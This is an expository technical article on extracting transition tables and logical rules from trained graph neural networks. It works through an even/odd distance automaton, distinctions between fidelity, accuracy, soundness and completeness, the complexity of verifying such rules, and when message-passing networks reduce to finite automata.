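# Extracting discrete rules from trained graph neural networks, and where the extraction fails

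## Graph neural networks, finite automata and cellular automata

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a road network, they are junctions and roads. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) lists antibiotic discovery, travel-time estimates in Google Maps and product recommendations at Amazon among the uses. A trained network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and nobody can read a procedure directly from them. Rule extraction tries to write that procedure in a form a person can follow, such as an automaton, a decision tree or a logical formula. This section starts with automata because the step that a graph neural network repeats has almost the same form as the step of a much older model, the cellular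 automaton.

### The message-passing update

Each node of the graph holds a state, which in an ordinary network is a vector of real numbers. At the start the state encodes whatever the input data record about the node, for instance the type of atom. The network then updates all nodes at once, several times over. In each step a node's new state depends on its own old state and on a summary of its neighbours' old states. For a node v at step t:

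h(v, t+1) = U( h(v, t), a(v, t) )

a(v, t) = AGG { M( h(v, t), h(u, t) ) : u is a neighbour of v }

Here h(v, t) is the state of v. The message function M turns a pair of states into a message, the aggregation AGG combines the messages from all neighbours into one value, and the update function U computes the next state. M and U are usually small trained neural networks. After the last step, a readout function turns the states into one output per node or one for the whole graph. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) put the scheme into this general form, with a sum as the aggregation, and showed that at least eight earlier models were instances of it. Their own networks predicted properties of small organic molecules.

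A computer has to store the nodes in some order, but a node's neighbours have no order in the graph itself. The aggregation must therefore give the same value for any order of the messages, as a sum, mean or maximum does. Renumbering the nodes then only renumbers the outputs, which is the condition Veličković sets for any function on graphs.

All nodes also share the same M and U, so a network trained on graphs of ten nodes will run without modification on a graph of ten thousand, though its answers may no longer be right. The formula of Gilmer and colleagues allows different functions at different steps, but in their experiments they used the same ones throughout. A network that reuses the same functions at every step is recurrent. Its whole computation consists of one local rule that every node applies repeatedly, and extraction aims to write down this rule.

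### Automata and their tables

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and finitely many possible inputs. It is in exactly one state at a time and moves between states in response to inputs. A subway turnstile is the usual example. Its states are locked and unlocked, and its inputs are a coin and a push. A coin unlocks the turnstile if it is locked, and a push locks it if it is unlocked. In the other two cases, the state doesn't change. A transition table lists the next state for every pair of current state and input, so the turnstile's table has four entries, which describe the machine completely.

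A cellular automaton consists of many copies of one finite automaton, each of which takes its neighbours' states as input. John von Neumann built the first one, with 29 states per cell, in his work on self-reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) defines cellular automata in general by a lattice of cells, a finite set of states, a local neighbourhood for each cell, and a deterministic rule that determines the cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood. Usually all cells update simultaneously.

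The Encyclopedia's example is a row of students in a classroom, each of whom will wear a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her is wearing one now. If 1 means a hat and 0 means none, the next states for the triples (left neighbour, student, right neighbour), listed from 111 down to 000, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Read as a binary number, these digits equal 90, so the rule is called Rule 90. Eight binary digits specify any rule of this type, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules.

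Graphs are less orderly than rows of desks. A node may have one neighbour or a thousand, and none of them is the left one. Grötschla, Mathys and colleagues (2024), in *GraphFSA*, therefore put an aggregation in front of the table:

a(v, t) = A { s(u, t) : u is a neighbour of v }

s(v, t+1) = T( s(v, t), a(v, t) )

The state s(v, t) is now one of a finite set, the aggregation A can take only finitely many values, and T is the transition table. In the main version, A counts the neighbours in each state up to a fixed limit b, so that the table doesn't grow with the graph.

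Counting living neighbours is enough for only 64 of the 256 rules for a row of cells, those that treat left and right alike. Rule 110, which is capable of universal computation, is not among them. But counting makes the rule tables much smaller. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network*, put the number of possible two-state rules on that neighbourhood at 2⁵¹². A rule that only counts living neighbours has two states times nine counts, or 18 entries, which leaves 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules, including the Game of Life.

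The equations of a graph automaton differ from the message-passing equations only in using finite sets of states instead of real vectors. This difference is large in practice. Even among neural cellular automata, which replace the hand-written rule of a cellular automaton with a trained network, most use continuous vectors as states, as Spitznagel and Keuper note. But a network with continuous states can still behave like an automaton. In *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, Bonet (2026) proves this for certain recurrent networks whose nodes can settle into only finitely many final vectors. A cellular automaton with those vectors as its states reaches the same result as the network.

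### A worked example: even or odd distance

Grötschla and colleagues trained a model to classify each node in a graph by whether its distance from a marked root node is even or odd, where distance is the number of edges on the shortest path. They obtained an automaton with four states. The root starts in s1 and every other node in s0. The final states f0 and f1 stand for "even" and "odd", and a node that enters one of them never leaves it.

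The limit b is 1 here, so the aggregation records only whether each of the four states is present among the neighbours. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible aggregated values, and with four current states the full table has 64 entries. Most of them fall together, because only the final states among the neighbours matter:

| Current state | Final states among the neighbours | Next state | Entries covered |
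|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | any or none | f0 | 16 |
| s0 | none | s0 | 4 |
| s0 | f0 only | f1 | 4 |
| s0 | f1 only | f0 | 4 |
| s0 | both f0 and f1 | (never arises) | 4 |
| f0 | any or none | f0 | 16 |
| f1 | any or none | f1 | 16 |

The root goes to f0 immediately, since its distance from itself is zero. Every other node stays in s0 until a neighbour is in a final state, and then takes the other final state.

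Now let five nodes A, B, C, D and E form a path, with A as the root.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s1 | s0 | s0 | s0 | s0 |
| 1 | f0 | s0 | s0 | s0 | s0 |
| 2 | f0 | f1 | s0 | s0 | s0 |
| 3 | f0 | f1 | f0 | s0 | s0 |
| 4 | f0 | f1 | f0 | f1 | s0 |
| 5 | f0 | f1 | f0 | f1 | f0 |

In step 1, only A changes. B's neighbours, A and C, begin the step in s1 and s0, neither of which is final, so B stays in s0. In step 2, B has a neighbour in f0 and moves to f1. C does not change until step 3, because its neighbours, B and D, are both in s0 when step 2 begins. D changes in step 4 and E in step 5. A sixth step would change nothing.

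The same reasoning covers every connected graph with one root. A node at distance d enters its final state in step d + 1. When that step begins, its neighbours at distance d − 1 have just become final, while any neighbours at distance d or d + 1 are still waiting. All its final neighbours therefore carry the same label, and the node takes the opposite one, which is correct. The table therefore needs no entry for a waiting node with both f0 and f1 neighbours. However, the argument depends on simultaneous updates. In a triangle, the two nodes other than the root are neighbours, so if one updated before the other, the second would have both an f0 and an f1 neighbour, and the table has no entry for that case.

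The automaton has to run until every node reaches a final state. On a path of 100 nodes with the root at one end, the last node reaches its final state in step 100. Extra steps don't change the result, because no node leaves a final state.

### Softmax and argmax

Each table entry is one state chosen from a list. Gradient-based training improves a model through many small changes to its parameters, so it cannot adjust such a choice directly. Two functions are usually used to address this problem.

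Softmax turns a list of real-valued scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate next states become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities change smoothly with the scores, as gradient-based training requires.

Argmax returns the position of the largest entry in a list, so for the same scores it picks the first state and discards the rest. Small changes to the scores leave its result constant except where it jumps to another position. Its gradient is therefore zero between jumps and can't guide training, so argmax is typically used only after training, when each table entry has to become a single state.

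### Why anyone wants the table

The distance automaton has 64 entries, or seven lines once they are grouped, so a person can check it case by case. One can also prove things about it, as in the argument above, which holds for graphs of any size. Nothing comparable is available when the state is dozens of real numbers, because there is no list of cases.

The table also works on graphs far larger than those in training. Grötschla and colleagues trained on graphs of at most 10 nodes, and their automaton had an accuracy of 1.00 on graphs of 100 nodes, averaged over ten runs. A recurrent graph neural network with continuous states also scored 1.00 on this test, but the table's advantage is that one can see why it is right and that it will still be right at a million nodes.

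Someone can read a rule table without understanding everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the social scientist Joshua Epstein: "We get macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge." Rule 110 has only eight entries, but it can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut for predicting what it will do from a given start. The distance automaton is easy to understand partly because its states have an obvious meaning and each node changes only once. A table of the same size without that structure could be easy to read, yet its reader could still be unable to predict the outcome on a large graph.

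Most work on explaining graph neural networks tries to identify the parts of an input that most influence a prediction, rather than to extract rules. The standard example, *GNNExplainer* (2019), searches for a small subgraph and a few node features that together have the highest mutual information with a trained network's prediction. In practice it learns a weight for each edge, and common implementations add penalties that keep the subgraph small and push the weights towards 0 or 1, as *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes. Later methods search or score differently, and a few rate whole subgraphs instead of single edges, but according to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) most techniques explain a model at the level of nodes, edges and node features.

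Suppose we used such a method to explain why node E in the example came out as "even". A good explanation would highlight the four edges from A to E, since removing any one of them would stop the root from influencing E. This is correct and mildly informative, but a network that had memorised its training data could produce the same explanation. Consider a second network that outputs "even" at distances 0, 2 and 4 and "odd" everywhere else. It agrees with the automaton at every node on the path of five nodes, but gives the wrong answer at distance 6. Its answer for E depends on the same four edges, so the highlighted subgraph would be the same for both networks, because highlighting identifies which parts of the input a network used but not what it did with them.

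People who work with these methods have reported related problems. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025), which applied GNNExplainer to the graph network NuGraph2, points out that an inference from a single graph is not guaranteed to hold for the problem as a whole. Veyrin-Forrer (2022) warns that readers tend to treat everything inside the highlighted region as responsible for the prediction, even a feature that is just as common outside it. Highlighting is still useful because it works on networks that weren't designed to have finite states, and *NuGraph2 with Explainability* recommends it for finding the causes of misclassifications.

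Decision trees are an alternative to a transition table for recovering the missing part. *GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024) builds them into the message-passing steps, so the trained model comes with a set of rules for each class in the dataset, whereas the usual methods explain one graph at a time.

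## What it means for an extracted rule to match a network

Suppose someone trains a network on the task of even and odd distances and then extracts an automaton from it. The target algorithm, the trained network and the extracted rule can each label a node. The network's accuracy is how well its labels match the target's, and the rule's correctness is how well its labels match the target's. The rule's faithfulness is how well its labels match the network's, which is what matters if the rule is to explain the network.

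All three are easy to confuse because they are usually reported as percentages on a test set. Grötschla and colleagues' accuracy of 1.00 for their distance automaton measures how well the rule matches the target. The same automaton would be a poor description of a network that makes mistakes.

### A rule can be more accurate than the network

Imagine a test on 100 nodes with these invented results:

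| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Network wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Suppose a network and an extracted rule each assign one of two labels to 100 nodes. The network labels 90 correctly and the rule 96, with both right on 88 and both wrong on 2. Because there are only two labels, they give the same label where both are wrong. They therefore agree on 88 + 2 = 90 nodes, a fidelity of 90%. To reach 100%, the rule would have to repeat all ten of the network's errors. In general, the rule and the network must disagree on at least as many inputs as the difference between their numbers of correct answers, so a rule with 96 correct answers could have a fidelity of at most 94% here. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. If each labeled 90 nodes correctly but they erred on different nodes, the fidelity would be 80%.

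Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, discusses Zhi-Hua Zhou's 2004 argument that wherever the network errs, a rule cannot match both the network and the target. Zhou concluded that people should decide which they want to match and ignore the other. Someone who wants a readable replacement for the network should maximise accuracy, and can then discard the network. Someone who will keep using the network needs fidelity. Bewley calls a rule that generalises better than the network an "actively bad result" for this second purpose, because it can hide the network's limitations. For example, if the eight nodes in the table that only the rule gets right all lie far from the root, a reader of the rule will wrongly expect the network to work at long distances.

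The conflict between fidelity and accuracy disappears if the network makes no errors, or if the rule reproduces all of them. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that converts an entire feedforward network into a list of rules. The full list has 100% fidelity, so its accuracy equals the network's. A shorter list is easier to read but loses a little fidelity and accuracy.

### Fidelity, soundness, completeness and equivalence

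Fidelity is accuracy with the network's predictions in place of the right answers, as the survey *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) defines it. For a rule R, a network N and a test set D:

fidelity = (number of inputs x in D with R(x) = N(x)) / (number of inputs in D)

The other three terms concern every possible input. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, define them for networks that predict missing facts in a database, and for if-then rules that derive such facts. For the distance task, let R(G) be the set of nodes in a graph G that the rule labels "even", and N(G) the set that the network labels "even". Then R is

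- sound if R(G) ⊆ N(G) for every graph G,
- complete if N(G) ⊆ R(G) for every graph G,
- equivalent to N if R(G) = N(G) for every graph G.

The table compares four rules with the earlier network that outputs "even" only at distances 0, 2 and 4. The comparison uses two paths, each with the root at one end.

| The rule labels a node "even" if its distance is | Fidelity, path of 5 nodes | Fidelity, path of 100 nodes | Sound | Complete |
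|---|---|---|---|---|
| any even number | 100% | 53% | no | yes |
| 0 | 60% | 98% | yes | no |
| any number at all | 60% | 3% | no | yes |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |

The top rule is the target algorithm. It has perfect fidelity on the short path but is not sound, because it labels a node at distance 6 "even" and the network does not. The rule that labels only the root "even" is sound but incomplete, and the rule that labels every node "even" is complete but not equivalent to the network. The last rule is equivalent to the network, so it repeats the network's error at distance 6.

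The two fidelity columns rank the rules differently. On the long path, the rule that labels only the root looks nearly perfect because the network outputs "odd" almost everywhere. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the test set. Soundness and completeness don't depend on the choice of test set. One graph is enough to refute them, but no test set can establish them. For certain restricted networks, Morris and colleagues prove that a finite check settles soundness, and *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that an equivalent set of rules exists.

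Whether a rule matches a network also depends on what counts as the rule. GraphTrail, a method from 2024, builds logical formulas over abstract concepts and shows the user a small subgraph for each concept. It reported a fidelity of 66% on a dataset of molecules. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, found that none of the subgraphs was chemically valid or occurred in the dataset. The 66% was the fidelity of the formula over abstract concepts, which users never see in that form. Geng and colleagues instead evaluate the final explanation on actual graphs and compare the result with the network's output.

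"Faithful" has other meanings in this literature. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls a highlighted subgraph faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary for a prediction, so the term there describes an explanation of one input rather than a general rule.

### The same outputs by different steps

The definitions above compare final outputs. A stricter comparison includes the states in between. Rule and network agree at every step if there is a fixed map π from the network's state vectors to the rule's states such that

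π( h(v, t) ) = s(v, t)

for every node v, every step t and every graph.

In a slow version of the distance automaton, every node waits one extra step before it takes its label. All nodes end with the same labels, so the two automata are equivalent, but a node at distance d gets its label in step 2(d + 1) instead of step d + 1. After 50 steps on a path of 100 nodes, the original automaton has labelled 50 nodes and the slow one 25. Whether they match depends on whether we compare only the final labels or also the labels after a given number of steps.

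An extracted rule can give the same final labels as a network on every input but compute them in different steps. Such a rule is enough for someone who wants to predict the network's decisions or prove that it never gives a certain output. Anyone who stops the run early, changes a state halfway through or feeds intermediate states into another program will notice the difference. If the aim is to learn how the network arrives at its answers, a rule with different steps is the wrong account.

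Computer scientists also disagree about when two algorithms are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, one using division and the other repeated subtraction. For 4 and 14, the first needs one division with remainder to reach the pair 2 and 4, and can then output 2. The second subtracts four times. Most mathematicians would call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but the difference matters to someone whose processor can't divide. Blass and colleagues conclude that there is no all-purpose notion of "the same algorithm", and that a useful one depends on its purpose.

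The strictest notion of a match considered here requires the rule and the network to have the same states, initial states and transition function, but it still ignores how each step is computed. In one example, a program that looks up 7 values per step counts as the same as one that looks up dozens. Likewise, a table of stored transitions and a small neural network that multiplies matrices can have the same transition function.

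A network's accurate outputs are weak evidence that it follows a particular algorithm's steps. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) trained graph attention networks, which weight the messages from different neighbours, on standard graph algorithms. They also wrote the algorithms directly into the weights of comparison networks to show what the correct internal steps would look like. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a root, the trained networks averaged 94.82% accuracy and the best reached 99.71%, but their attention resembled the algorithm's only slightly at the start and then diverged. On Bellman-Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, even networks trained on the intermediate steps predicted only the early ones well. Across their experiments, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between accuracy and faithfulness to the algorithm's steps.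 They compared networks with target algorithms, not with extracted rules, but their results imply that a rule that fits such a network's outputs, even almost perfectly, may still describe steps the network doesn't take.

Other architectures leave less freedom in how a network can fit its training data. Bellman-Ford repeatedly sets each node's distance estimate to the smallest value of a neighbour's estimate plus the length of the connecting edge. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that when a simple network also aggregates by taking a minimum, perfect accuracy on a small, carefully chosen training set forces its parameters to implement a step of Bellman-Ford. *MINAR* (2026) recovers the corresponding circuit from a trained two-layer network. During training, however, the whole network generalised before the circuit's parameters did, so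 for a while its good outputs did not depend on a finished circuit.

A stepwise match can also be too easy to find. If π can be any function, it can do the computation itself, and Saldyt and Kambhampati report that a surprising amount of their networks' computation took place in the layers that decode the states. A good account of a network's internals may not be unique, either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network trained to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true) and finds many circuits inside it that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, each with several valid interpretations. Stepwise agreement is therefore most convincing when π is simple and the researchers fixed it before the test.

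### What checking costs

Measuring fidelity requires only running both systems on a test set. Checking a rule on all inputs is much harder, even for an ordinary feedforward network that takes a fixed list of numbers instead of a graph. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies rules of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ", where φ and ψ combine linear inequalities. The network's units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Deciding whether such a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. If a counterexample exists, a short certificate can prove it, but every known method for deciding whether the rule holds takes exponential time in the worst case.

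The proof that checking a rule is hard turns a logical formula into a network whose output, for inputs between 0 and 1, can reach 1 exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output stays below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast way to check rules would also solve satisfiability, a famously hard problem, quickly. The result also covers networks whose units are only on or off.

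Wurm also asks whether any network could obey every rule in a set, and whether the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. Both questions are co-NP-hard. A finite set of such rules can completely determine a ReLU network's function only if that function is constant, because wherever the output varies, one can change the function slightly within a small region without breaking any rule. This argument depends on outputs that vary continuously, so it does not apply to a model that can only be in one of a few states.

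Graphs add a further difficulty because their size is unlimited. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every message-passing network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph leads to a given output. The proof assumes sum aggregation, ReLU networks for the update and readout, exact arithmetic, graphs of unlimited size with enough neighbours per node, and sufficiently expressive node labels. It constructs networks that output 0 only on graphs that encode a solution to Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about matching strings. The rule "the output is never 0" holds for such a network exactly when no such graph exists, so no algorithm can check even this one rule for every such network.

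The problem becomes decidable if the network classifies single nodes and each node has at most d neighbours. A network with k layers can use information from at most k edges away, and there are only finitely many tree shapes with that depth and degree. Sälzer and Lange convert the network's computation on each shape into an ordinary feedforward network and check these feedforward networks one by one. But the problem becomes undecidable again if one can require some node to have an edge to every other node.

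Later work has shown how the difficulty depends on the network's arithmetic. Each row covers the problem of deciding whether any graph makes the network produce a given output. The ReLU rows come from *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024), as summarised in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025). The lecture notes also cover the basic fixed-precision case, and the last two rows come from *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025).

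| Network and graphs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| ReLU, undirected graphs | undecidable |
| ReLU, directed graphs | NEXPTIME-complete |
| ReLU with values capped at 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| Numbers with a fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with a summary of the whole graph | NEXPTIME-complete |
| The same, on graphs with at most N nodes | NP-complete |

A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. A NEXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time method. Knowing that such problems are decidable is therefore of little practical help. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, an existing program checker took dramatically longer to verify such networks on graphs with two nodes than on graphs with one.

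Comparing a network with an automaton can be undecidable even when the inputs are strings instead of graphs. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks that read a string symbol by symbol and assign it a weight. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a network is equivalent to a given weighted or probabilistic finite automaton, or compute the distance between them.

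### Why a finite table can be checked

If the network's states are restricted to the four symbols of the distance automaton, and its aggregation to the same 16 values, then the update function U can receive only 4 × 16 = 64 different inputs, even if it is a trained neural network with thousands of weights. We can run U on each input and compare the output with the table.

If the rule and the network give the same result in all 64 cases and start from the same states, they agree at every step on every graph. They agree at step 0 by assumption. If they agree at every node at step t, each node has the same state and the same aggregated value in both. On any graph, that combination is one of the 64 cases, so their states at step t + 1 also agree.

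The number of cases grows quickly. With k states and counts up to b, the table has k(b + 1)ᵏ entries. For b = 1, that is 10,240 entries with ten states and about 21 million with twenty, which a computer can still handle. An ordinary network also has finitely many states in practice, because computers store numbers with limited precision. But a state made of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, which is too many to check.

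A mismatch in the table is harder to interpret than a match. The distance automaton never uses the entries for a waiting node that has both "even" and "odd" neighbours, so a network could differ there without effect. In general, it is impossible to identify all such unused entries and exclude them from the comparison. Kuusisto and Reiter (2017), in *Emptiness Problems for Distributed Automata*, study identical finite-state machines that sit on the nodes of a directed graph and update simultaneously. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether there is a graph on which some node enters a given state. This remains true if no node can return to a state it has left, as in the distance automaton. The question becomes decidable if all nodes stop changing after a fixed number of steps.

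Principato, Esparza and Czerner (2025), in *Undecidability of the Emptiness Problem for Weak Models of Distributed Computing*, extend this to undirected graphs and to machines that count neighbours up to a fixed limit. They consider seven classes of automata, which differ, for instance, in whether nodes may revise their verdict. For six of the classes, no algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts at least one graph. The proof uses the graph as the tape of a Turing machine, so the automaton accepts some graph exactly if the machine halts.

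Therefore, no algorithm can decide in general whether two such automata have the same outputs. When one of them rejects every graph, this would require deciding whether the other accepts any. Comparing their tables entry by entry always finishes, but it is a stricter test, since automata with different tables can have the same outputs.

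## When a message-passing network is a finite automaton

We can compare a network with a table entry by entry only if the network's own update can be written as a finite table. This is possible if each node's state comes from a finite set and the aggregation takes only finitely many values.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose every node holds 0 or 1 and the aggregation sums the neighbours' states. There are only two states, but a node can have any number of neighbours, so the sum can be any whole number and the list of cases is infinite. A network that ignores the neighbours and adds 1 to each node's state at every step has trivial aggregation but infinitely many states.

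The aggregation has to be simple as well as finite, because an aggregation with few values can still hide most of the computation. For example, an aggregation could return 1 if the number of neighbours is prime and 0 otherwise. The table that uses this value would be tiny, but a reader would learn little from it without knowing what the 1 stands for.

### Counting up to a limit

Counting neighbours only up to the limit b, or bounded counting, meets both demands. For each state q, the aggregation records

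min( b, number of neighbours in state q )

With b = 2, the possible values are 0, 1 and "2 or more".

Grötschla and colleagues took the idea for GraphFSA from the stone age model of distributed computing, which Yuval Emek and Roger Wattenhofer published in 2013. The preprint, *Stone Age Distributed Computing* by Emek, Smula and Wattenhofer (2012), is about networks of biological cells or nanoscale devices, which are far less powerful than computers. All nodes run the same randomised finite-state machine, and neither its number of states nor the counting bound b may depend on the graph, including the number of neighbours a node has. In the preprint, the counting rule is named "one-two-many", after a theory that some small isolated cultures have words only for 1, 2 and "many". The model is still used, for instance in *Self-Stabilizing Algorithms in the Uniform Port Model* (2026).

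In the original model, a node counts only one kind of message at a time, determined by its current state, so each state has only b + 1 cases. Emek and colleagues prove that such a machine can simulate one that counts all kinds at once by counting them one after another. But the node has to store the earlier counts, so the simulation replaces the cases saved in the table with additional states.

Networks whose states are vectors can also have bounded aggregation. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, call an aggregation k-bounded if its value stays the same when every multiplicity above k is replaced with k. Taking the maximum in each component is 1-bounded, because repeating a vector never changes the maximum. For neighbours with vectors (3, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 4), it gives (3, 4). Adding the two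 largest entries in each component is 2-bounded and gives (5, 8). The ordinary sum, which gives (7, 10), and the mean are not k-bounded for any k. Many networks that learn graph algorithms aggregate with a maximum, so their aggregation is bounded by design, although their states may still take infinitely many values.

### How large the table gets

For m states, the table has m(b + 1)ᵐ entries. Each of the m counts can take b + 1 values, so there are (b + 1)ᵐ possible aggregated values for each current state.

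| States m | Limit b | Aggregated values | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 2 | 729 | 4,374 |
| 7 | 1 | 128 | 896 |

All of these tables would be exact, but an exact table can be too large to read. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 4,374 entries would need about 12 hours and would probably still not understand the automaton.

Some large tables have short descriptions. The bottom row has the dimensions of a protocol by Emek and colleagues that finds a maximal independent set. This is a set of nodes with no edges between them, to which no other node can be added without breaking that condition. The protocol has seven states and only tests whether certain messages are present. It fits in a single diagram because each transition depends on very few of the seven possible messages. A table learned from data need not have this structure.

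Limits on the graphs can make some entries irrelevant. With six states and b = 2, only 78 of the 729 aggregated values can occur if no node has more than three neighbours, which leaves 468 entries instead of 4,374.

The formula also assumes that the aggregation records a count for every state. Suppose a node's state is one 8-bit number, so that m = 256. If the aggregation records which of the 256 states are present, the table needs 256 × 2²⁵⁶ entries, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹. If it returns only the largest neighbouring number, it has 257 possible values, including one for a node without neighbours, and the table needs 65,792 entries. Bonet obtains a similar reduction for networks with maximum aggregation whose possible final vectors can be put in a single order.

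### Floating-point networks

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits and a limited range of exponents, so a network that uses them has finitely many states.

A floating-point sum is also bounded, though less obviously. In a system that keeps two significant decimal digits, repeatedly adding 1 raises the total to 99 and then to 100. The next exact total would be 101, which rounds back to 100, so the total stays at 100. A node with 100 neighbours that each send a 1 therefore gets the same sum as a node with 1,000. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the same thing happens at 16,777,216.

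*Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a limit on counting exists for every floating-point system, provided that the network adds the numbers in increasing order. The order matters because of rounding. With two digits, 1 − 1 + 0.01 is 0.01, but 1 + 0.01 − 1 is 0. If a network added messages in the order the computer stores the nodes, it could give different answers for nodes with identical positions in the graph. For numbers with 24 binary digits, the proof gives a limit of about 59 million, so the bound matters more for theory than for reading a table.

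Ahvonen and colleagues define a floating-point network as one with floating-point states and bounded aggregation. They prove that recurrent networks of this kind express exactly the same node properties as finite automata with bounded counting. One direction follows from the definition, because such a network is already an automaton of this type. For the other, they build an equivalent network for any given automaton, using only sums, matrix multiplication and an activation function that clips values to between 0 and 1.

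A logic called the graded modal substitution calculus has the same expressive power. A program in this logic gives each node several true-or-false variables, with one rule for the starting value of each variable and another for its updates. The rules can use "and", "or", "not" and "at least k neighbours satisfy ...". The distance automaton can be written as follows:

| Variable | True at the start | True after a step if, before it, |
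|---|---|---|
| S1 | at the root | (never) |
| S0 | at all other nodes | S0 was true and no neighbour had F0 or F1 |
| F0 | nowhere | F0 or S1 was true, or S0 was true and a neighbour had F1 |
| F1 | nowhere | F1 was true, or S0 was true and a neighbour had F0 |

These four rules replace 64 table entries, but the general translation of Ahvonen and colleagues would not produce them. It creates a variable for every state and writes out the neighbour counts for every entry, so its programs are about as hard to read as the table.

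### Real-number networks

With real numbers, a state can take infinitely many values and an exact sum can grow without limit. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that recurrent networks with real numbers have the same expressive power as automata with a countably infinite set of states and exact counting. Countably many states are enough, even though there are uncountably many real numbers, because every state that occurs arises from a finite graph with finitely many possible labels after a finite number of steps. There are only countably many such combinations.

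The corresponding logic allows infinitely many ordinary formulas to be joined by "or". It is powerful because the theorem places no restriction on the aggregation and update functions. In one step, a network can test whether a node's number of neighbours is prime, or whether that number belongs to a set for which no computer program can decide membership. Nobody could train a network to perform the second test, so the theorem is best read as an upper limit on what trained networks can compute.

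Ahvonen and colleagues also cover the mixed cases, which show that both conditions are needed:

| Numbers | Aggregation | Same expressive power as |
|---|---|---|
| floating-point | bounded | finite automata with bounded counting |
| floating-point | unrestricted | finite automata with exact counting |
| real | bounded | infinite formulas with a limit on the counts |
| real | unrestricted | infinite formulas with any counts |

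Only the top row guarantees a finite table over neighbour counts.

For many properties, it makes no difference whether a network uses floating-point or real numbers. Monadic second-order logic consists of formulas about nodes, edges and sets of nodes. If a property is definable in this logic and a real-number network can express it, then so can a floating-point network and a finite automaton with bounded counting. *Graph neural networks and MSO* (2025) gives a second proof, using distributed automata instead of the original proof's tree automata. The theorem guarantees only that the automaton expresses the same property, so the automaton may reach the network's answers through entirely different steps.

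Real numbers are also less of a problem if the network has a fixed number of layers and bounded aggregation, which counts at most k copies of the same vector among a node's neighbours. Cuenca Grau and colleagues prove that such a network can produce only finitely many vectors. If n vectors are possible before a layer, at most n(k + 1)ⁿ are possible after it. With two possible node labels and k = 1, this bound is 8 after one layer and 2,048 after two, and after three it has 620 digits. A recurrent network has no last layer, so the argument gives no finite bound for it.

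### What bounded counting cannot express

The Weisfeiler-Leman test is the usual benchmark for the expressive power of graph neural networks. It colours each node by its label, then recolours all nodes in rounds. Two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and the same number of neighbours of every colour. No message-passing network of the kind described here can distinguish two nodes that always have the same colour. For example, the test cannot distinguish a ring of six unlabelled nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours.

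Bounded counting is strictly weaker than the test. With b = 2, a node with two red neighbours has the same aggregated value as a node with three, whereas the test separates them in the first round. More steps do not always help. For example, in two unlabelled stars, one with two leaves and one with three, all leaves start in the same state, and so do both centres. Each leaf's only neighbour is its centre, and both centres have "2 or more" neighbours in the leaves' state. All leaves therefore have the same state as each other at every step, and so do both centres.

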